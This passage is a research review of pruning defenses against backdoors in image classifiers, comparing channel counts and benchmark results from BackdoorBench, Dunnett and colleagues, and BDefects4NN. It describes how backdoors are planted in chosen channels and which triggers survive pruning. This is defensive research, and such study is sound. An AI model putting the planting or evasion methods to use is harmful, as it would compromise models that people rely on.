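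By default, the defense selects the top 15% of channels, which would be 720 in PreAct-ResNet18 and about 826 in VGG-19. It then zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most and retrains the network. After retraining, average attack success was 2.18% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 5.06% on VGG-19. Because the 15% is set in advance, the channel counts don't measure how many channels the backdoor used.

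Lin and colleagues also compared partial resets with zeroing every weight in the selected channels of PreAct-ResNet18, before any retraining. They selected more channels until attack success was almost zero. For the patch attack, clean accuracy was then 69.53% with whole channels removed and 80.94% with the partial reset. The difference was six to nine points for three other attacks. Removing whole channels can therefore remove useful weights in a full-sized ResNet as well as in a small VGG, at least when the defender reduces attack success to almost zero.

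### Gradient-based pruning and reweighted channels

Dunnett and colleagues rank filters by gradients instead. They calculate the loss on triggered images with their correct labels, then score each filter by the average absolute gradient of that loss over the filter's weights. They remove the filter with the highest score, recalculate the scores and repeat. They stop pruning when clean accuracy falls below a set level or the loss has not improved for several rounds, then retrain the network on clean and triggered images. The defender must have a good reconstruction of the trigger.

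The method removes one filter per round, so the number of rounds would give a channel count, but the published results include only attack success and accuracy rates. With 100 images per class, the patch attack still succeeded 7.30% of the time on PreAct-ResNet18 and 26.22% on VGG-19. An attack that reduces the number of color levels in the image succeeded 43.55% of the time on PreAct-ResNet18 and 22.04% on VGG-19. The blended attack succeeded about 3% of the time on PreAct-ResNet18 and about 2% on VGG-19. Neither architecture was consistently easier to repair, and retraining affects all these figures.

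Dunnett and colleagues also tested EfficientNet B3 and MobileNet V3 Large on traffic signs. Gradient-based pruning and ANP were both less effective on these networks than on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19 with the same dataset, and the results varied more between trials. FT-SAM, which retrains the network without removing channels, was also less effective. Pruning could be harder in these networks because removing one channel changes the weighting of others, but that wouldn't explain the FT-SAM results. Since the difficulty isn't specific to pruning, it doesn't show that backdoors occupy more channels in these networks.

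## Benchmarks that run the same pruning defenses on many attacks and networks

Many of the channel counts so far come from a single network per attack. Benchmark suites run the same defenses on hundreds of backdoored networks, so they better show what holds across triggers and architectures. However, they almost always report attack success and accuracy after pruning, not the number of channels removed. The BDefects4NN database partly fills this gap because its developers chose the channels in which they planted each backdoor.

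### BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo

*BackdoorBench* (2022) tests nearly every combination of eight attacks and nine defenses on five architectures, four datasets and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. It reports 8,000 evaluations in total, including 800 without any defense. Only two of the nine defenses, FP and ANP, look for backdoor channels.

The software for the extended 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* includes 20 attacks and 32 defenses, including EP, BNP, CLP and RNP. The published experiments pair 12 attacks with 16 defenses on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, a transformer that mainly uses attention layers instead of convolutions. A full grid would have 15,360 combinations, but *BackdoorBench* reports 11,492. Some may be missing because ANP, EP and BNP rely on batch normalization, which ConvNeXt and ViT don't use.

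TrojanZoo (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a similar suite with eight attacks and 14 defenses. According to the *BackdoorBench* paper, TrojanZoo analyzes trigger size and transparency, data complexity, whether a backdoor survives transfer to another task, and how much a defense reduces accuracy. None of these topics concerns how many channels carry the backdoor.

The 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* scores each defense by its defense effectiveness rate, which is the fall in attack success minus the fall in clean accuracy, plus one, divided by two. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. A defense that cuts attack success from 100% to zero but lowers clean accuracy by ten points scores (1 − 0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.95. Most defenses scored high against the patch attack, while scores against the blended attack were low on all four datasets. The score also depends on the attack's initial success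 rate, so even a perfect defense can score only 0.7 against an attack that started at 40%.

### What BackdoorBench shows about pruning

Wu, Chen and colleagues did not tune each defense for each network. According to *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, they used the settings recommended in the original papers where these existed. Otherwise, they looked for settings that reproduced the original results and kept them everywhere else. They argue that a defender has no rule for choosing better values, so sensitivity to settings is part of a method's performance. This is a sensible way to compare defenses, but it makes the number of removed channels depend heavily on the settings.

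For example, the 2022 paper gives ANP's stopping rule as a fixed mask threshold of 0.2, but the supplement lists a 10% tolerance for the relative drop in clean accuracy. This tolerance determines how many channels FP and ANP prune. Under the supplement's rule, a PreAct-ResNet18 that starts at 93.90% clean accuracy could fall to about 84.5%. The number of channels removed would then mostly measure how much pruning the network can withstand, regardless of the backdoor's size.

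The only two channel counts in the papers, 328 at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%, come from running ANP on networks with the SIG wave backdoor. The developers explain the higher count by saying that heavier poisoning makes backdoor channels easier to identify. Another possible reason is that the network trained at 10% never sees a clean image with the target label. SIG is a clean-label attack and each CIFAR-10 class contains 10% of the training images, so every image in the target class carries the wave if the rate is a share of the whole training set.

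The results for the label-consistent attack, which is also clean-label, fit this explanation. Before any defense, the network correctly classified 99% of the clean images set aside for fine-tuning at a 5% poisoning rate but 92% at 10%. The developers think this shows that heavy poisoning makes a network fit clean images less well in general. But misclassifying most clean images from one of the ten classes could also cause the drop. ANP's masks have to keep the loss on clean images low, so some of the extra 138 channels it removed from the SIG network may have been blocking recognition of the target class. The increase from 328 to 466 therefore doesn't show that the backdoor occupied more channels.

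The effect of the poisoning rate varies with the defense. On PreAct-ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, attack success after FP tended to rise with the rate and then fall sharply. After CLP, it kept rising in most cases. The developers suggest that more channels carry the backdoor at higher rates, which makes it harder for CLP to remove them without harming accuracy, but they didn't count the channels. ANP did fairly well at all five rates, with a few exceptions, while results for EP and BNP varied from attack to attack.

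Wu and colleagues also repeated the 2022 poisoning-rate experiments with five random seeds. Results varied little across seeds for most defenses, including ANP, so the trends on this architecture are unlikely to come from one unusual training run.

Changing the pruning setting of ANP, CLP or EP strongly affected both attack success and clean accuracy. In the supplement, a higher mask threshold usually helped ANP against the patch and SIG attacks but made little difference against the input-aware attack. This would make sense if ANP had given the channels important to the input-aware attack such low mask values that even a low threshold removed them.

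### Architecture in BackdoorBench

The 2022 paper reports that most defenses except ANP failed on PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. According to the supplement, there are no ANP results for VGG-19 because the version used has no batch normalization, so the exception can apply only to PreAct-ResNet18. ANP also removed most backdoors from DenseNet-161, but it was less effective against SIG on EfficientNet-B3.

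EfficientNet-B3 is a poor test of pruning in this benchmark because low attack success after pruning may only mean that the attack had never worked. At a 5% poisoning rate, the patch, label-consistent, SSBA and WaNet attacks all failed to plant a working backdoor in it. The developers trained every network without extra techniques such as data augmentation, and EfficientNet-B3 reached only 64.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

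The 2024 version includes a measurement of single channels called the backdoor activation ratio. The developers ran images through a network, half of them with the trigger, found the images that activated each channel most strongly, and calculated the share of these that carried the trigger. If 90 of a channel's top 100 images carry the trigger, its share is 0.9. The developers recorded the highest share in each layer.

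The ratios were fairly stable across datasets and attacks in PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny but varied widely in VGG-19, where they were sometimes low even in the last layers. The developers suggest that shortcuts may amplify the backdoor's signal. But the ratio also closely followed attack success, and WaNet, SSBA and an attack that reduces the number of colors generally worked less well on VGG-19. A low ratio may therefore reflect a weak backdoor. The measure uses only the channel with the highest value in each layer, so it would be the same whether one channel or 50 responded to the trigger.

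### The benchmark of 288 scenarios

Dunnett and colleagues adapted the BackdoorBench software for a larger test of methods that repair a network after training. They combined eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates, for 8 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 288 scenarios:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack | Patch, blended, SIG, low-frequency, SSBA, input-aware, BPP, WaNet |
| Architecture | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalization, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large |
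| Dataset | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny-ImageNet |
| Poisoning rate | 1%, 5%, 10% |

The BPP attack reduces the number of colors in an image. Dunnett et al. tested 16 defenses, each with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class, and repeated every test ten times with different clean images. They ran 122,236 experiments instead of the 138,240 in a full grid, partly because one defense ran only on CIFAR-10, another didn't work with MobileNet, and CLP uses no images.

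Repeats of a scenario used the same backdoored network with different defender data. If each scenario had one network, the results for each attack come from 36 networks and those for each architecture from 72. The studies that counted channels used far fewer networks.

Attack success is one of the three measures, all of which are ideally zero. The other two compare results after repair with the network's original clean accuracy. The accuracy reduction ratio is the share of clean accuracy lost, so a fall from 90% to 81% gives 0.1. The recovery difference ratio is the gap between original clean accuracy and the repaired network's accuracy on triggered images, divided by original clean accuracy. If original clean accuracy was 90% and the repaired network gives the true label to 72% of triggered images, the ratio is (90 − 72)/90 = 0.2.

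None of the newer pruning methods beat the medians of FP (2018) on all three measures, though ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD came close. (NPD adds a layer that scales channels down instead of removing them.) RNP and a method that masks individual weights were designed to improve on ANP, but both left a higher attack success rate than ANP did. The comparison somewhat favors FP because it retrains the network after pruning, while ANP, BNP and CLP don't.

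The medians also don't show complete failures. FP, BNP and CLP stopped most backdoors, so their median attack success was low, but each had a long tail of high values from backdoors that still worked. FT-SAM and SAU, which retrain the network without removing channels, were more consistent but reduced clean accuracy somewhat more.

### Results by attack

Blended and SSBA were the hardest attacks to remove. Across most of the better defenses, they had higher median attack success and more variation than the other attacks. BNP worked well against BPP but was the worst defense against Blended. Results for the patch attack also varied widely, although it is the oldest and simplest attack in the set.

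Dunnett and colleagues also grouped the attacks into static ones, which add the same trigger to every image, and dynamic ones, which vary the trigger with the image. Most defenses removed the dynamic backdoors more easily. This result contradicts the idea that a varying trigger makes a backdoor harder to prune, and it is consistent with the low channel counts for the input-aware attack.

Trigger type may not be the cause of the difference between the static and dynamic groups. WaNet is in the dynamic group, although it applies the same warping field to every image. More importantly, the attacker controls the whole training process in three of the four dynamic attacks (input-aware, BPP and WaNet), but only alters the training data in SSBA and the four static attacks. SSBA is also one of the two hardest attacks to remove. The training procedures may therefore make the other three dynamic backdoors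 easier to remove, whether or not their triggers vary. Testing this would require training networks on static triggers with the procedures that WaNet and the input-aware attack use.

### Results by architecture, dataset and poisoning rate

ANP and NPD both left noticeably more attack success on MobileNet than on the other architectures. CLP reduced clean accuracy much more on EfficientNet than on the others. BNP had a similar effect on accuracy across architectures, but how well it stopped attacks varied.

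CLP's losses on EfficientNet suggest that some of the channels it flags there matter for ordinary pictures. EfficientNet's reweighting layers could make the damage worse. The networks may also have been fragile before pruning, since Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default configurations, which had produced the weak EfficientNet in 2022. They also report attack success after repair without excluding cases where the attack failed from the start.

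Repair was less reliable on harder datasets. After ANP, attacks succeeded more often on GTSRB (43 classes) than on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), and most often on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). ANP's worst accuracy losses were also larger on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Most methods other than CLP and SAU also became worse at restoring the correct label as the number of classes grew. This is partly due to chance, since a network that no longer outputs the attacker's label has 199 other possible outputs on Tiny-ImageNet and only nine on CIFAR-10.

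Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning rate made little difference to most methods, although FT-SAM did much worse at low rates. BackdoorBench had found large effects, but each of its curves covers one attack on one architecture and dataset. Dunnett and colleagues pooled all attacks, architectures and datasets at each rate, so a rise for one attack could cancel out a fall for another. They also left out the two lowest rates, 0.1% and 0.5%.

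On Tiny-ImageNet, SIG may have poisoned the same images at all three poisoning rates, because a clean-label attack on one class can poison at most 0.5% of the images. This assumes that the rate has the same meaning for SIG as for the other attacks.

The amount of clean data mattered less for pruning than for retraining. With two images per class instead of 100, attacks succeeded more often after ANP, but clean accuracy stayed about the same for both BNP and ANP. Most methods that retrain the whole network lost much more accuracy when images were scarce.

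### Why attack success is not a channel count

A pruning defense run at a fixed setting can stop an attack after removing five channels or 300. If the attack still works, the backdoor may be spread across many channels, or the defense may have missed a single important one.

The published material doesn't distinguish these cases. The supplement by Dunnett and colleagues lists the settings and gives box plots for all the defenses, but not how many channels each one removed. BNP and CLP both used a cut-off of three standard deviations on every dataset, which limits how many channels they could remove from a layer but doesn't show how many they did. FP and ANP could prune until clean accuracy had fallen by a tenth, so their channel counts would not be minimums even if they were published.

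Researchers could still obtain the counts from the poisoned datasets and network weights available for download on the *BackdoorBench* website. They could run ANP, BNP and CLP on these networks, record each channel the defenses set to zero, and then restore the channels one by one to see which were necessary. This would take much less computing than retraining the networks.

### Two channels in one study, the hardest attack in another

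In the eight-attack comparison, Zheng and colleagues used BNP to stop a blended attack by removing two channels. In the 2024 benchmark by Dunnett and colleagues, BNP did worse against the blended attack than any other defense. The results seem to differ because Zheng and colleagues lowered the cut-off until the attack failed, while Dunnett and colleagues kept it at three standard deviations, so BNP could have missed channels just below it.

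That explanation doesn't work for the network in which Zheng and colleagues counted channels. When BNP had removed two channels, no other channel was beyond the cut-off, so the two must have stood out more than nearly all the others. BNP also cut that attack's success rate to 2.71% at the default cut-off of three standard deviations.

The backdoor must therefore have been easier to detect with BNP in some networks than in others. The two-channel result comes from one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. The benchmark result covers 36 scenarios on other architectures, two more datasets and lower poisoning rates. In PreAct-ResNet18, the benchmark network most similar to ResNet-18, some of the stored statistics describe a channel's output only after the shortcut has been added. This could make a mismatch harder to detect with BNP, a problem similar to the one Lin and colleagues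 suggested for CLP.

This explanation is incomplete, because a blended backdoor also survived ANP on an ordinary ResNet-18 in the 2025 tests by Iwahana and colleagues. How visible the channels are seems to depend on the particular network and method.

The two findings are compatible. A blended backdoor can depend on as few as two channels, and standard pruning methods often fail to find the channels that matter. The number of channels that carried the backdoor in the networks where BNP failed is still unknown. A researcher with the trigger could measure it by ranking the channels by their effect on the attack and removing them in that order until the attack fails. The count would show whether BNP had missed just two or three channels or the backdoor was spread across hundreds.

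SSBA raises a similar problem, because Zheng and colleagues counted its channels only on Tiny-ImageNet. The 2024 benchmark includes CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, so Zheng and colleagues may not have counted channels in networks comparable to some of the benchmark's hardest SSBA networks.

### Planting backdoors in chosen channels

In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into known channels of clean networks. They ranked the channels in each layer by how much each contributed to recognizing the target class, then divided the ranking into groups so that some backdoors went into important channels and others into unimportant ones. The four group sizes were one or two channels per layer, 5% of each layer, 10% and 20%. In VGG-16, which has 4,224 channels in 13 layers, the smallest size is 13 to 26 channels and the largest is about 845.

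They used four attacks. For the patch attack, the blended attack and TrojanNN, they trained only the chosen channels and the output layer on poisoned data, keeping all other weights fixed. TrojanNN designs its patch to activate particular neurons strongly. The fourth attack, Qi and colleagues' subnet replacement, trains a narrow network to detect the trigger, writes that network's weights over the chosen channels and cuts their connections to the other channels.

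Xiao et al. made 2,640 attempts, with 55 groups for each combination of four attacks, four architectures and three datasets. They kept the 1,654 networks in which switching off the chosen channels reduced attack success by more than 50 percentage points. Of these, 621 used CIFAR-10, 577 used GTSRB and 456 used CIFAR-100. Attack success averaged 99.28%, and clean accuracy was 7.23 points lower than in the original networks.

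### How the overlap score works

Each method had to identify the infected channels. Xiao and colleagues set ANP, CLP and two general fault-finding methods to select exactly as many channels in each layer as were infected. For these four methods, the test therefore measures whether they can find the right channels when the number is given.

The score is a weighted version of the Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap between two sets. Let *m* be the number of infected channels, *w* the share of the infected channels' total contribution to the backdoor that comes from those the method found, and *U* the number of channels that are infected, named by the method, or both:

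score = *w* × *m* / *U*

Suppose ten channels are infected and a method flags ten, five of them correctly. Then *U* is 15. If all the infected channels contribute equally, *w* is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 10/15 = 33%, even though the method found half the infected channels. If the five correct ones provide 80% of the contribution, the score rises to 53%.

The average over six methods on CIFAR-10 was 17.64%. This understates how well pruning methods perform, because two of the six, FP (2.31%) and Neural Cleanse (5.97%), identified channels only in the last layer before the output, while the backdoors ran through every layer. The other four averaged 24.4%, with CLP at 41.80% and ANP at 36.05%.

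The table gives average scores across the four architectures on CIFAR-10. SLICER identifies the channels that contribute least to clean images, and deepmufl makes small changes to the network and tests their effects. The last column shows the approximate score for choosing channels at random.

| Infected channels per layer | CLP | ANP | SLICER | deepmufl | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
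| One or two | 81.8% | 34.3% | 4.6% | 4.4% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 39.1% | 39.1% | 11.4% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 36.7% | 17.2% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 34.2% | 16.7% | 13.6% | 11.1% |

CLP found most of the infected channels when there were only one or two per layer, but did little better than chance when 20% of channels were infected. ANP's score stayed between 34% and 39%. The rise in deepmufl's score is mostly due to chance, since infected channels are easier to hit when there are more of them.

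CLP's usual cut-off can't explain its decline, because the test fixed the number of channels it had to identify. A likely reason is that a backdoor carried by one or two channels needs large weights in them, while a backdoor spread over hundreds needs only small changes to each. If so, when CLP removes a naturally learned backdoor with little loss of accuracy, that is some evidence that the backdoor depends on few channels.

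### What happened when the channels were removed

Xiao and colleagues then pruned the channels each method had identified. They also pruned the true set, which a perfect method would have identified. Each cell shows the average drop in attack success, then the average drop in clean accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Infected channels per layer | CLP | ANP | True set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 94.9 / 0.4 | 80.3 / 9.4 | 95.3 / 0.0 |
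| 5% | 79.4 / 16.6 | 92.9 / 4.8 | 83.9 / 13.4 |
| 10% | 59.4 / 45.7 | 89.1 / 15.0 | 90.9 / 24.2 |
| 20% | 27.2 / 54.0 | 78.2 / 35.1 | 94.8 / 45.8 |

At 5%, pruning the channels ANP chose reduced attack success more and lowered accuracy less than pruning the channels that actually contained the backdoor, even though ANP's overlap score was only 39.1%. The network also needed some of these backdoor channels for ordinary pictures, and ANP could avoid pruning some of them while still removing enough of the backdoor to stop it.

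The set of infected channels therefore differs from the smallest set a defender must remove. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and selects the channels that respond to it most, shows this even more clearly. On VGG-13 networks with one or two infected channels per layer, it selected only one or two channels, all in the last convolutional layer. Pruning them cut attack success by 84.8 points on average and reduced accuracy by 0.8 points. The infected channels in earlier layers remained, but their signal no longer reached the output.

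On ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the same procedure cut attack success by only 33.3 and 22.0 points. Neural Cleanse's overlap scores were also much lower on these networks, so it probably identified the wrong channels. The result therefore doesn't show that a ResNet needs more channels removed.

### Scores by attack and architecture

Because the size of the infected set is fixed, these networks can show whether the trigger itself makes channels harder to find. The difference between the patch and blended attacks was small. On CIFAR-10, CLP's average score was 2.18 points lower for the blended attack. A blended trigger therefore doesn't always hide its channels from CLP, although CLP has failed against blended backdoors that networks learned through ordinary training.

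Subnet replacement had a larger effect. In ResNet-18, ANP scored 21.9 points lower on it than on the patch, averaged over the four sizes. An isolated set of channels may respond differently to ANP's weight changes than channels that still exchange signals with the rest of the network.

Xiao and colleagues also planted three other attacks in VGG-13, including SIG, which uses a wave trigger, and kept 94 networks. With one or two infected channels per layer, CLP scored 76.5% on SIG, not far below its average of 87.5% for the four main attacks on VGG-13. With 5% of channels infected, it scored 7.0% on SIG, compared with 35.2% on the main attacks. With 10% infected, it scored 2.5% on SIG, which is below chance. ANP scored between 25% and 33% on SIG at the three larger sizes. A wave trigger thus seems harder for CLP to locate only when many channels carry the backdoor. With so few networks, part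 of the gap could come from which ones passed the 50-point filter.

According to Xiao and colleagues, defenses were about 2.21 times as effective on VGG as on ResNet. They suggest that ResNet's shortcuts make infected channels harder to find. But 2.21 is the average of six methods' ratios, and Neural Cleanse's ratio of 5.4 raises it considerably. Architecture had a much smaller effect on the two best methods, CLP and ANP. CLP's average score was 43.5% on the two VGGs and 40.1% on the two ResNets. ANP's was 41.0% on the VGGs and 31.1% on the ResNets, with most of the gap due to ResNet-34.

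Compact networks were harder to defend by pruning. Another 47 networks with patch backdoors were split between MobileNetV2 and WideResNet-16-4. On MobileNetV2, CLP's score fell from 42.4% at the smallest size to 7.2% at the largest, and ANP's fell from 33.6% to 19.0%. On WideResNet-16-4, ANP scored no higher than 15.9% at any size. These results agree with ANP's weaker results on MobileNet in the 2024 benchmark and suggest that ANP has trouble ranking channels there, even when the number of infected channels is a fixed share of each layer.

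### How planted backdoors may differ from learned ones

In ordinary training, a network learns the backdoor and the clean task together and can use any channel for either. Xiao and colleagues instead added the backdoor to an already trained network and forced it into a set of channels that ran through every layer. Ordinary training might have put the backdoor in two channels of one late layer, or in a few hundred scattered channels.

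The filter makes the difference larger. Xiao and colleagues kept only networks where the chosen channels mattered a great deal, and discarded 37% of their attempts. In some of the discarded networks, the retrained output layer and the unchanged channels may have been able to sustain the backdoor together. Redundant backdoors like these are among the hardest to count, and the database contains few of them by design.

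Removing the true set also lowered accuracy by 45.8 points at the largest size, which looks unusual because researchers have stopped many naturally learned backdoors with almost no loss. The drop is partly because removing a fifth of every layer damages any network. Some of the networks were also already weak. VGG-16's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.27% with one or two infected channels per layer and 59.48% when 20% were infected.

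Xiao and colleagues compared their planted backdoors with one made by training a complete VGG-13 on a patch attack. The trigger changed channel activations by similar relative amounts in both, and the relative changes in the channels' Lipschitz constants were also similar. This supports using the database to compare ranking methods. But the check covered only one attack on one architecture, and similar average changes don't show that the two kinds of backdoor occupy similar numbers of channels. They chose to plant backdoors rather than train the whole network because full training could let every channel learn part of the trigger pattern.
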